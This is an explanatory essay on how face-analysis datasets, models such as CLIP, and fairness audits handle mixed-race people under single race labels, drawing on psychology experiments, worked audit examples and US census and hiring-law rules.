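A tool that can give each person several labels needs only seven yes/no outputs to express the same 127 answers. Naomi's picture then serves as an example of both groups, which makes much better use of scarce data. But the groups overlap, so their sizes no longer add up to the number of people, and most methods for measuring fairness assume that each person is in one group. Suitable data are also rare. The US census collects answers in this form, but a widely used public dataset from the Census Bureau's annual survey reduces mixed-race answers to "two or more races".

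Ticking two boxes also does not show how much each identity matters to someone. Naomi may think of herself mainly as Black and also tick "White" for her father's sake. This scheme still loses the least information of the five, but Doh and colleagues do not recommend it, because they would rather give up race labels in machine learning altogether.

### Mixed-race people in the MORPH-II mugshots

MORPH-II, a standard dataset for estimating age and race from faces, shows how single labels affect training data. It contains 55,134 police mugshots of 13,617 people, taken between 2003 and 2007. In *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018), Yip, Bingham and colleagues, who did not create the dataset, checked its records for contradictions and relabelled the 33 people whose race records conflicted. They moved one woman to "Other" because, in their judgement, she "did not clearly exhibit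 only one race".

The paper first says that MORPH-II puts people who identify as mixed-race under "Other", but later says that the dataset labels them as only Black or only white. The second account is probably closer to the truth for most of them. Before the clean-up, "Other" contained 20 people, or 0.15% of the total. In the 2000 census, about 2.4% of Americans reported more than one race. At that rate, about 330 people in MORPH-II would have been mixed-race, and most of them must have had a single-race label. People in mugshots are not a random sample of Americans, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

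Yip and colleagues came across the problem when they tried to account for mixed ancestry in age estimates. Their program had one age estimator for Black faces and another for white faces. It combined the two estimates, weighting each by the race classifier's output for that race. If the outputs were 0.6 for "Black" and 0.4 for "White", and the estimators gave 30 and 35 years, the combined estimate would be 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 35 = 32 years.

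On a trial set of 1,000 pictures, this slightly reduced the average error in all eight test groups. On a larger set of 20,560 pictures, it reduced the error in four groups and increased it in the other four. The researchers suggest that the race labels may be partly to blame. Everyone in the larger set was labeled either "Black" or "White", including any mixed-race people. Someone with 70% Black and 30% white ancestry might be labeled "Black", and a classifier trained on such examples might learn to classify all mixed-race people as Black.

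This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the different spread of ages in the two sets may also have affected the results. Better labels would not have produced the weights that Yip and colleagues wanted, either. A classifier trained on people who had ticked both boxes would learn to predict yes for both, but it could not learn the proportions 70 and 30, because no label contained them.

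### "The label describes appearance, not ancestry"

A vendor could reply that its tool describes how Naomi looks, not who her parents are. This is a good reply for some mixed-race people. If nearly everyone who sees Naomi takes her for Black, then "Black" fully describes how others see her, and a study of racial profiling may need no other label.

But some faces look both Black and white to the same observer, and a single label leaves out part of their appearance too. Duke University's *How people perceive multiracial faces isn't always so black and white* reports that other faces look Black to some people and white to others, and that this can depend on the observer's own race. Even when annotators who must choose one race all choose "Black", they may each have found it only slightly more fitting than "White". The reply therefore shows that the argument applies to fewer people, but doesn't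 refute it.

### "Many mixed-race people choose one identity themselves"

Barack Obama, whose mother was a white American and whose father was a Black Kenyan, is the best-known example. The White House confirmed that he ticked only "Black, African Am., or Negro" on his 2010 census form, according to CBS News' *Obama's Census Choice*. The form listed 15 race categories (U.S. Census Bureau, *The Word "Negro"*, 2010), and he could have ticked both "Black" and "White" or written in his own answer (The Week, *Race*). Two years before the census, he had already said that "the term African-American really does fit" (UPI, 2010).

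If self-identification is the standard, "Black" is the correct label for Obama, because he identifies as Black. Insisting that he is "really" mixed would overrule him. The argument against a single label does not apply to people who identify with one group, whatever their parents' races.

Barack Obama marked only "Black" on the 2010 census, but more than two million people marked both "Black" and "White", up 134% from 2000, according to figures in Pew Research Center's *Multi-Race and the 2010 Census*. Some of them surely look much like Obama. A tool that uses only faces will tend to give them all the same label, which will match his answer and contradict theirs. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) warns researchers against guessing, because multiracial people may identify mainly with one of their groups, with all of them or with none. The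 same person may also give two races in one survey and one in the next. Obama's answer is informative because he could have given another, whereas a single-label tool would return one race for him whatever he chose.

### "More training data will solve it"

More data would solve part of the problem. A network trained on many blurred pictures may do better on Martin's, and one trained on many mixed-race faces will estimate more accurately how annotators label them. But it cannot learn more than that from their labels. If annotators split 50%, 45% and 5% over faces like Naomi's, a perfect network trained on their votes will output 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. It will print "Black", and half of the annotators will disagree. A million more pictures labeled the same way would not change these numbers.

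Khan and Fu's comparison of four datasets also suggests that differences in labelling matter more than the number of pictures. MORPH-II could be ten times as large and still contain no one labelled "Black and White". Asking the people already in such a dataset which boxes they would tick would help Naomi more than adding more pictures.

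## How people and models sort mixed-race faces

Few face datasets record which race boxes people like Naomi would tick, so the label on her picture depends on how observers see her. Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022) cite a 2006 finding by Saperstein that observers' labels matched the self-identified race of over 97% of people who called themselves only Black or only white, but just 50% of people who called themselves multiracial.

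American law once classified mixed-race people by hypodescent, the rule that assigns them to the race of their lower-status parent. Traces of the rule remained in 1985, when a Louisiana appeals court ruled that Susie Phipps, the great-great-great-great-granddaughter of a white planter and his Black mistress, could not change her official race from "colored" (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, *Evidence for Hypodescent and Racial Hierarchy*, 2011). Psychologists have tested whether people still follow the rule when they judge someone's race, and the results depend heavily on who is judging and which answers they can give.

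### When the only answers are "Black" and "white"

In *Black + White = Black*, Peery and Bodenhausen (2008) showed people racially ambiguous faces with short profiles. Each face was a morph, an equal computer-made blend of a Black person's photograph and a white person's. Participants then quickly decided whether each face was Black or not, and whether it was white or not. Lewis (2016), in *Arguing that Black is White*, reports that they judged the morphs to be Black 57.5% of the time and white 41.5% of the time. When the profiles had described a mixed family and cultural background, they judged the morphs to be Black 67.0% of the time and white 24.7%.

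The increase from 57.5% to 67.0% is better evidence of hypodescent than the 57.5% itself. Hypodescent is a rule about descent, so someone who knows nothing about a person's parents can't apply it and can only say what the face looks like.

Ho and colleagues therefore began by asking 217 people to imagine a child rather than look at a face. The child had two white grandparents and two who were either Black or Asian. Participants rated the child from 1 (completely Black or Asian) to 7 (completely white), with 4 meaning "equally" both. The average was 3.77 for half-Black children and 3.86 for half-Asian ones. Both averages lean slightly towards the minority group, but by more than chance would explain.

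The lean toward the minority label was stronger under time pressure. In two further experiments, with 19 and 24 white participants, Ho and colleagues showed family trees for at most 2.5 seconds and asked yes/no questions such as "Is the grandson White?" When half the grandparents were white, participants said yes to the minority label more often than to "White". When only one of the four grandparents was Black, participants in the second of these experiments accepted "Black" and "White" about equally often. When only one was Asian, they accepted "White" more often. The researchers think this difference reflects the American racial hierarchy, in which Asian people have a higher status than Black people.

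Ho and colleagues also used morphs that changed gradually from one race to another. Ho gives thresholds from a task of this kind in the University of Michigan's *Along Those Lines*. When participants started with a white face, they said it had become a minority face once it was 40–45% Black or Asian. When they started with a Black or Asian face, they didn't call it white until it was almost 70% white. A half-and-half face therefore counted as a minority face in both directions. The thresholds could easily differ for other faces, however, because the first morphing experiment in the 2011 paper used only three composite faces, one per race, each made from photographs of four men.

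In Harvard Gazette's *One drop rule persists* (2010), Sidanius calls hypodescent against Black people "a relatively powerful force within American society". The experiments support this when people know someone's ancestry and have to answer quickly. For judgements based on faces alone, there is another explanation.

### The observer's own background

Most participants in these experiments were white or lived among mostly white people, so they may have noticed whatever was unusual to them. Lewis tested this on two groups of students at a British university. Nineteen were white and British, and fewer than 10% of the people they knew were Black. The other 18 were Black, came from African countries and had been in Britain for less than six months, and fewer than 10% of the people they knew were white.

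Both groups saw the same 300 Facebook profile pictures. A hundred came from groups for mixed-race people, such as "Mixed race London". For each picture, the students answered separately whether the person would describe themselves as Black and whether the person would describe themselves as white.

| Judgement of the 100 mixed-race faces | White British students | Black African students |
|---|---|---|
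| Black, not white | 60% | 14% |
| White, not Black | 14% | 50% |
| Both | 7% | 9% |
| Neither | 14% | 24% |

(The columns don't quite add up to 100% in the original.) The two groups agreed on more than 90% of the Black and white faces but gave nearly opposite answers for the mixed-race ones. Lewis suggests that the less familiar part of a person's ancestry stands out, whatever its social status. If everyone perceived race by hypodescent, the African students would also have seen most of these faces as Black.

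The experiment rules out a universal tendency to see mixed-race faces as Black, but it can't show that familiarity is the cause, because the two groups also differed in race and nationality. It also doesn't explain the family-tree results, since participants in the first of those experiments saw no faces. In 2023, Albuja, Gaither and colleagues found a pattern similar to this experiment's. White participants more often saw multiracial faces as Black and Black participants more often saw them as white, according to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences. Multiracial participants showed less bias, though they too chose "White" more often.

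Naomi's label in a dataset may therefore depend on where the developers hire annotators. A team in Cardiff might mark her as Black and a team in Lagos might mark her as white. The annotators in each city could agree closely with one another, so the developers would see no sign of a problem.

### When "multiracial" is an option

In *Natural ambiguities*, Chen and Hamilton (2012) had 134 American students sort each face as quickly as possible by pressing a key for "Black", "White" or "Multiracial". The morphs came from earlier experiments by Peery and Bodenhausen, who had also run a version with more answer options and no time limit. Participants in all three rows of this table had no information about the person's ancestry.

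| Experiment with half-and-half morphs | "Black" | "White" | "Multiracial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peery and Bodenhausen, quick yes/no questions | 57.5% | 41.5% | not offered |
| Peery and Bodenhausen, no time limit | 4% | 16% | 79% |
| Chen and Hamilton, quick choice of three | 9% | 33% | 58% |

When "Multiracial" was offered alongside "Black" and "White", most people chose it. Those who still chose a single race picked "White" about four times as often as "Black", the reverse of hypodescent. This may be because people who noticed a face's African features chose "Multiracial" instead of "Black", so the single-race answers came mainly from people who hadn't noticed those features.

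Students took about 1.3 seconds to choose "Multiracial" correctly, compared with 0.9 seconds for "Black" or "White". In later experiments, a shorter time limit or a distracting mental task made students worse at recognising mixed-race faces, but not Black or White faces. Annotators paid per picture have reason to hurry, so adding a "mixed" button may help less than the untimed result suggests.

Chen and Hamilton also compared morphs with photographs of people who had one Black and one white parent. Students called 68% of the morphs and 62% of the real faces multiracial. But when they chose a single race, they chose "Black" for 63% of the real faces and only 32% of the morphs. The difference between 63% and half could be chance, since only 38 students took part and each saw eight mixed-race faces. Still, students leaned towards "White" for the morphs but not for the real faces, which is a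 good reason to be careful with conclusions about hypodescent based only on morphs.

In 2019 Nicolas, Skinner and Dickter included "Hispanic" and "Middle Eastern" among the possible labels for Black–white faces. Observers often place such faces in a group to which neither parent belongs, and the researchers found no difference in how often this happened between ten morphed faces and ten real ones.

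People rarely choose "multiracial" when they have many labels to choose from. American online workers given nine options, including "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern", picked "Biracial or Multiracial" for only 13% of real multiracial faces when the pictures were cropped to an oval, and for 23% when the hair was visible. Similar workers correctly labelled 96% of Black faces and 90% of white ones. The multiracial faces included Asian–white as well as Black–white ones, so these figures are not directly comparable with the table above.

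FairFace's annotators could choose "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" but had no mixed-race option. They therefore probably put some people with a Black and a white parent in one of those two groups, just as Alex Moreira's annotators chose "Latino Hispanic".

### What CLIP does with half-and-half faces

Models that learn from captions never see a form with fixed race categories, but they may still pick up people's habits. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and does the same with a piece of text. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. To measure how well a text t fits a picture i, users calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists:

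cos(i, t) = (i₁t₁ + i₂t₂ + … + iₙtₙ) / (|i| × |t|)

Here |i| and |t| are the lengths of the two lists when they are treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To use CLIP as a race classifier, a developer writes one sentence per category and picks the category whose sentence is most similar to the image.

Wolfe and colleagues started with the Chicago Face Database, which has standardised photographs of 597 American volunteers and their self-identified race. They paired Black, Asian and Latino volunteers with white volunteers of the same gender. For each photograph, they looked for the input that made an image generator reproduce it. They then moved from one input to the other in 20 equal steps:

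gₖ = g₀ + (k/20) × (g₂₀ − g₀)

The input g₀ produces the minority volunteer's face, g₂₀ produces the white volunteer's, and g₁₀ is halfway between them. Because the researchers blended the generator's inputs instead of the pixels, the results look like photographs of new people. They made 1,000 such series for each combination of race and gender and compared every picture with two sentences, such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person". The table shows how often the minority label fitted better.

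| Series | 75% minority | 50% minority | 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–white women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–white women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–white women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Black–white men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–white men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–white men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

Wolfe and colleagues find hypodescent in four of the six groups. The evidence is strong for the three groups of women but weak for Black–white men. With 1,000 independent pictures, the observed 53.8% would be compatible with a true share between about 51% and 57%. The actual range is probably wider, because each volunteer's face appears in several series. The other two groups of men lean slightly towards "White".

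CLIP's pattern also differs from people's. Ho and colleagues found stronger hypodescent for men, while CLIP shows it mainly for women. Wolfe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which may make the model more sensitive to women's features. In the human experiments, Black–white people got the minority label more readily than Asian–white people, but among women, CLIP gave it more readily to Asian–white faces. If the model had simply absorbed the American racial hierarchy, its results should have followed that hierarchy more closely.

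A simpler explanation is that CLIP underuses the label "White". When its developers had it label faces from FairFace, it chose "White" for only 58.3% of the faces that annotators had marked as white. For the other six groups, it agreed with the annotators 91.3% of the time. In the morph series, the images' similarity to "White" hardly changed as the faces became whiter, and it closely followed their similarity to a sentence that just said "person". Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats white as the default race. Captions may be the reason, since people rarely mention race when they describe a picture of a white person. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found that such models also associate being American with being white.

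If this is right, CLIP's decision depends mostly on whether a face has enough features linked to "Black", "Asian" or "Latina" in captions. That would produce something like hypodescent without any rule about mixed-race people. Naomi would get the same result either way, but the remedy would differ. A developer could correct a general tendency to underuse the label "White" by adding a constant to its score, though this would also move some people with no white ancestry into the "White" group.

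Wolfe and colleagues also compared the faces with 25 pleasant words, such as "love", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "disaster". In the Black–white series, the better a picture fitted the label "Black", the more CLIP associated it with the unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. In the Asian–white series, the correlation was reversed.

CLIP's results, like the students' answers, changed when more labels were available. Wolfe and colleagues added "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race" for the Black–white men, and on average "mixed race" fitted the faces in the middle of the series better than "Black" or "White" did. The similarity score for "mixed race" was higher for faces closer to the Black volunteers and fell as the faces became whiter, rather than peaking at the half-and-half point. CLIP seems to treat "mixed race" partly as a weaker form of "Black".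 "Multiracial" fitted worse than "White", so the wording of the label also mattered.

These results come from a single version of CLIP, which was already public in 2021. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues examined 43 CLIP models in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* and found human-like biases in first impressions of faces across three model families. Such biases are therefore not limited to one model, but the study did not look at race labels. The 2022 percentages are a poor guide to current vision-language models, which can answer in sentences. A new test should record how a model describes a face when it is not given a list of races, as well as which label it picks from a list.

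### Morphs, real people and generated "mixed-race" faces

A morph that is 50% Black and 50% white does not correspond to a person with one Black and one white parent, because children don't inherit the average of each facial feature. They may have one parent's nose and the other's hair, and siblings can look quite different. The generator's halfway point is a midpoint between two lists of numbers, so people may not see the face as half Black. Wolfe and colleagues add that a generator trained mostly on white faces may lighten the skin of the faces it produces.

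Lewis points out that most Black Americans have some European ancestry, so a 50% morph of a Black and a white American represents someone with less than 50% African ancestry. Using such morphs could make hypodescent look weaker than it would with the child of a Nigerian and a Swede.

Real photographs avoid these problems, and an extension of the Chicago Face Database has pictures of 88 volunteers who identify as multiracial. They also reported the backgrounds of their parents and grandparents. The online workers who had nine labels to choose from were judging these faces.

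Other workers judged 88 morphs with the same oval crop and called 22% of them multiracial, compared with 13% for the real faces. By this measure, morphs fit people's idea of a mixed-race face better than real mixed-race faces do.

Morphing may explain part of the difference. The workers saw the morphs among ordinary photographs of Black, white, Asian and Latino people, so the morphs may have stood out. Another group of workers rated the morphs as more attractive and more heavily edited than the cropped photographs of real multiracial people.

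A developer who lacks photographs of mixed-race people could also use an image generator to make some. But the generator may produce only a narrow range of mixed-race faces. If so, a classifier trained on its pictures would mainly learn to recognise those faces, and might be no better at classifying people like Naomi's lighter-skinned brother. An audit that used such pictures would also miss errors on faces outside that range.

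### Kairos and the ethnicity app

Kairos, whose sample scores appeared earlier, opened its race classifier to the public in the summer of 2017 through its Diversity Recognition app. People uploaded a selfie, and the app gave them percentages for five categories: Black, White, Asian, Hispanic and Other. More than 10 million people used it this way, according to *Karios retires diversity recognition app*, the company's 2018 announcement that it was withdrawing the app.

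Veritone, another AI company, reports that the app described the actress Michelle Rodriguez as 50% Hispanic, 38% white, 5% Black, 3% other and 2% Asian, and the actress Lucy Liu as 99% Asian. Percentages may have seemed fairer to mixed-race users than a single label, because someone like Naomi could see both of her groups in the answer.

Reactions ranged from praise to offence, and some users wrote in to explain how they identified. Kairos maintained that most people would get "a spot-on result" but admitted that its five categories did not cover the world's diversity. Its chief executive wrote that failing to identify a man of mixed Asian and European descent was as concerning as failing to identify a woman of African descent. He proposed training on more varied pictures, including pictures of people who identify as "mixed". This would not have helped much while the app could not give "mixed"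 as an answer.

The complaints were only part of the reason for the withdrawal. Kairos announced it after news reports about Amazon's Rekognition and the police. The company, which opposed police use of commercial face recognition, said the public could no longer clearly distinguish such uses from entertainment. It also conceded that the app would give some users an inaccurate and possibly offensive result.

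Kairos had advertised the app as a quick alternative to genealogy, promising "a highly accurate breakdown of your ethnic makeup" within seconds, according to Veritone. But such scores don't measure shares of ancestry, and a 50–38 split can mean that the classifier was unsure.

The categories could not have described ancestry either. Many Hispanic people have European, African and Indigenous American ancestors, so "50% Hispanic, 38% white" might count the same Spanish great-grandmother twice. Indigenous American ancestry had no category. High scores were no more reliable as guides to ancestry. A man who looks very much like his Korean mother could have received 99% Asian, the same result as Lucy Liu, even though his father is white.

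## What single race labels do to fairness audits

Race labels also matter for tools that don't predict race, such as those that classify gender or rank job applicants, because auditors sort people by race to compare error rates. But if the list of races has no place for mixed-race people, auditors must either put them in a group that only partly fits or leave them out, and this choice changes the result.

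### One tool, four results

In an invented example, auditors test a gender classifier on 900 Black people, 900 white people and 200 people who, like Naomi, are both. The tool misclassifies 90 of the Black people (10%), 18 of the white people (2%) and 40 of the mixed-race people (20%).

| Where the 200 mixed-race people go | Error rate, Black group | Error rate, white group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
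| All in the Black group | 130 of 1,100 = 11.8% | 18 of 900 = 2.0% | 9.8 points |
| Half in each group | 110 of 1,000 = 11.0% | 38 of 1,000 = 3.8% | 7.2 points |
| All in the white group | 90 of 900 = 10.0% | 58 of 1,100 = 5.3% | 4.7 points |
| Nowhere | 90 of 900 = 10.0% | 18 of 900 = 2.0% | 8.0 points |

The tool behaves identically in all four audits, but the largest gap is twice the smallest. None of the audits shows the 20% error rate for mixed-race people, so anyone who reads just one will think the tool serves Black people worst.

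Auditors can end up with any of these results without meaning to. Annotators who see most mixed-race faces as Black will put most of them in the Black group, while the African students in Lewis's experiment would have put more of them in the white group. Researchers who collect only clear-cut examples of each race leave mixed-race people out.

The even split in the table also assumes that the tool has the same error rate on both halves. Suppose instead that annotators put the 100 darker-skinned people in the Black group, and that the tool makes 30 of its 40 errors on them. The error rates become 12.0% and 2.8%, and the gap grows from 7.2 to 9.2 points. A pattern like this is quite likely, because the annotators' labels and the tool's results both depend on the same faces.

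Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive a general formula for what happens when people end up in the wrong group. They apply it to insurance prices, but it works for error rates too:

rⱼ = (n₁ⱼe₁ + n₂ⱼe₂ + … + nₖⱼeₖ) / (n₁ⱼ + n₂ⱼ + … + nₖⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the true error rate of group i, nᵢⱼ is the number of people from group i whom the auditors put in group j, and rⱼ is the error rate they report for group j. Each reported rate is an average of the true rates, weighted by the number of people from each true group. For the top row of the table, this gives (900 × 10% + 200 × 20%) / 1,100 = 11.8%. Mixed-race people make up less than a fifth of that group, so their 20% error rate raises the average by less than two points.

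The formula holds only if the misplaced people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group. It fails in the example with the darker-skinned half, and it often fails when a computer model assigns the labels.

### How many people a separate group needs

Auditors could avoid the whole problem by reporting mixed-race people separately, but they would need enough of them. Doh knows of only one public face dataset with mixed-race people who reported their own identity, the extension of the Chicago Face Database with its 88 volunteers. The usual margin of error for a measured rate p in a group of n people is

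1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a tool gets 10% of 88 people wrong, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 88), or about six percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. The tool might be nearly as accurate for mixed-race people as it is for white people in the example, or considerably less accurate than it is for Black people.

| People in the group | Margin at a measured rate of 10% |
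|---|---|
| 40 | ±9.3 points |
| 88 | ±6.3 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 900 | ±2.0 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. The 88 volunteers include Black–white and Asian–white people, and auditors who reported on them separately would have even smaller groups.

An audit can easily miss a real difference in error rates when one group is small. Suppose the true error rates are 20% for mixed-race people and 10% for Black people, and an audit includes 900 Black people but only 40 mixed-race people. A standard significance test would miss the difference about two times in three. A result of "no significant difference" may therefore mean only that the auditors tested too few mixed-race people.

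Results for small groups can also look more solid than they are. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, trained several models on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, varying which racial groups the training data included. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 64.7% for Hispanic defendants and from 62.3% to 65.2% for those under "Other". Mickel takes this as evidence that the choice of categories has real effects. But the published percentages imply that the test set had only 102 Hispanic defendants and 69 "Other" defendants, so the ranges amount to differences of three people and two people. The models differed more on the 45 Hispanic defendants who did reoffend, flagging between 16 and 21 of them. This may well be a real effect, but 45 people are too few to estimate its size.

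### When a model predicts race first

Auditors often have no race data. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, except on a voluntary basis. Regulators have therefore estimated it using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the racial make-up of people who share an applicant's surname with that of the applicant's neighbourhood. Auditors of face-analysis tools can similarly estimate race with a classifier, as Wei and colleagues did when they used FairFace on generated faces.

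*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) includes an example in which single labels exaggerate a lending gap. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has 30 and 70. A bank lends to everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it lends to 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. If an auditor knows only people's addresses and labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood "advantaged" and everyone in the poor one "disadvantaged", the measured gap is 100 points.

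The auditor's mistakes exaggerate the gap because they and the loans both depend on where people live. The same thing can happen when auditing a gender classifier on photographs of faces. If a race classifier is more likely to label a woman "Black" when her photograph is dark, and the gender classifier also makes more mistakes on dark photographs, the group labeled "Black" will contain too many of the gender classifier's mistakes and the gap will look too wide. If the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the mislabeling only mixes people from different groups, and the gap will look too narrow.

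Chen and colleagues also analysed about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They predicted race from the neighbourhood alone and gave applicants a label only if its probability was above a threshold. The resulting labels exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 generally exaggerated the gaps further, and it left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%.

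Chen and colleagues proposed instead counting each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities. This gives the correct gap of 40 points in the example with two neighbourhoods, but it underestimated the gaps in the mortgage data. It also does little for mixed-race people. If a model gives everyone like Naomi 0.5 for "Black" and 0.5 for "White", each of them counts as half a person in each group, and the invented audit would again report 11.0% and 3.8%.

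Developers face a related problem if they train a tool to treat groups equally but have the wrong labels for some people. Wang, Guo and colleagues proved in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) that a tool that meets a fairness target for the labelled groups can miss it for a true group by at most the share of that group's members who are mislabelled. If 10% of a group's members have the wrong label, a tool that looks perfectly fair could be off by up to ten percentage points for that group. This simple version of the limit requires that the labelling mistakes leave each group's total size unchanged.

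Wang and colleagues then took 48,842 US census records with the labels "white", "black" and "other" and changed between 10% and 50% of the labels at random. A model trained in the ordinary way still met the fairness target for the groups defined by the changed labels, but it missed the target for the true groups, and by more as more labels were changed. Two methods designed to allow for wrong labels met the target on average at every level tested, though their models made more errors overall.

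This limit does not protect mixed-race people if the scheme has no label for them, because all of them then have the wrong label and the tool could miss the target for them by any amount. One of the two methods can in principle handle true groups that differ from the labelled ones, if developers have a smaller dataset that records both. Wang and colleagues left experiments on this case to future work.

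Xin and colleagues predicted the race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, and compared the predictions with the voters' own answers. Overall, 81% matched. But the method correctly labelled only 13% of the 54,639 voters in the category "Others", and labelled 41% of them white and 21% Black. This category probably includes most of the voters who reported more than one race.

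They then compared car insurance prices, using the average for each voter's postcode, age group and gender. The table shows how much more each group would pay per month than white voters.

| Group | Voters' own answers | Effect of mixing groups alone | Predicted race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Others | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

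Mixing alone would have narrowed every gap, but the prediction method made more mistakes in neighbourhoods dominated by one race. Prices also depend on the neighbourhood, so predicted race exaggerated the gap for Black voters and "Others" and understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters. An auditor with only the predictions could not have known which gaps were too wide.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), Kallus, Mao and Zhou calculate the full range of gaps that fit the available data. This range can be wide. Suppose a race classifier labels 100 faces "Black", and a survey suggests that 30 of these people would tick both "Black" and "White". The tool under audit gets 20 of the 100 wrong. The error rate for mixed-race people could be anywhere from zero, if none of the errors are on their faces, to 67%, if all 20 are. The auditor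 can't narrow this down without knowing who the 30 people are. In other cases, the range may be narrow enough to prove that a gap exists.

Companies still use predicted race because they often lack better data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. The company combines these answers with probabilities based on surnames and locations to check the systems that rank people and content. It does not assign any member a single race, and it encrypts the probabilities and deletes them after adding them up. Osoba and colleagues argue that without any measurement, important biases would go undetected.

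That is a good reason to use probabilities for large groups, but they are probably much less reliable for mixed-race people. The surname method includes "multiracial" as one of its six groups, according to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024). But a surname usually comes from one parent, and many mixed-race people live in neighbourhoods where most people are not mixed-race.

### The form changes the size of the group

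Asking people directly avoids these prediction errors, but the answers depend on the form. In the US census, the share of people reporting more than one race rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. Changes to the questions and to how answers were processed probably explain much of this rise. For instance, someone might tick "White" and then write a second origin on a line that asks about their origins. If officials code that entry as another race, they will count the person as multiracial, even if the person has never identified that way.

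This change in the census count affects both the size of the mixed-race group in an audit and who is in it. A sample of 2,000 people that matched the census would include 58 mixed-race people by the 2010 figure and 204 by the 2020 figure. At a measured error rate of 10%, the margin of error would shrink from 7.7 to 4.1 percentage points. The error rate could also change, even if the tool stayed the same, because many people in the larger group would previously have counted as white, Black or another race.

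The categories are about to change again, because the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the federal standards for race data, revised them in March 2024 (OMB, 2024). In *OMB’s Race/Ethnicity Standards Mean for the Census Bureau*, the Census Bureau's Rachel Marks lists the main changes: a single question on race and ethnicity, a new "Middle Eastern and North African" category, and a requirement to collect more detailed answers. The older standards counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, so auditors who relied on them couldn't check whether a tool made more mistakes on this group.

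The revision is still in force, but agencies have more time to adopt it. OMB postponed the deadline for their action plans from September 2025 to March 2026 (OMB, 2025), and then to 28 March 2027 (OMB, 2026). Existing federal surveys and forms must comply by 28 September 2029, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. The standards are meant to make race data comparable across federal datasets (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026), but until agencies finish the change, auditors may have to compare data from old and new forms.

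### Fixed categories in research

Machine-learning researchers rarely collect their own race data. Doh and three co-authors reviewed 78 papers from two leading conferences, ICML and CVPR, in 2023 and 2024, selected for title words such as "fair". Forty-five explicitly discussed fairness between groups, and 29 of those used racial categories. All 29 took fixed categories from existing datasets. COMPAS appears in nine papers, and two face datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, appear in four and three respectively.

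The review shows that fixed race categories are common, but not how often they distort results. Papers that audit a tool without mentioning fairness in the title may handle race differently from the papers reviewed. Still, a researcher who reuses COMPAS or FairFace can't report results for mixed-race people separately, because neither dataset has a label for them.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

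New York City's rules for hiring tools do include mixed-race people. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who screen applicants with automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the highest share for any group. The groups come from a federal employment form, and one of them is "Two or More Races (Not Hispanic or Latino)".

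The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a sample audit of a tool that selects 96 of 213 applicants with two or more races (45%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), an impact ratio of 0.87. The difference in selection rates is 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The "two or more races" category also excludes anyone who is Hispanic, so someone with a Black mother and a Hispanic father who ticks both boxes counts only as Hispanic.

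Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) recommends that New York City abolish this exception because it lets auditors omit the groups that the law should protect. The paper's population figures show how the exception could affect mixed-race people. Non-Hispanic women of two or more races make up 1.83% of the city's population, and men 1.57%. Together they are above the threshold, but the law also requires separate ratios for each combination of race and sex. If applicants resembled the city's population, auditors could omit the ratios for both mixed-race women and mixed-race men.

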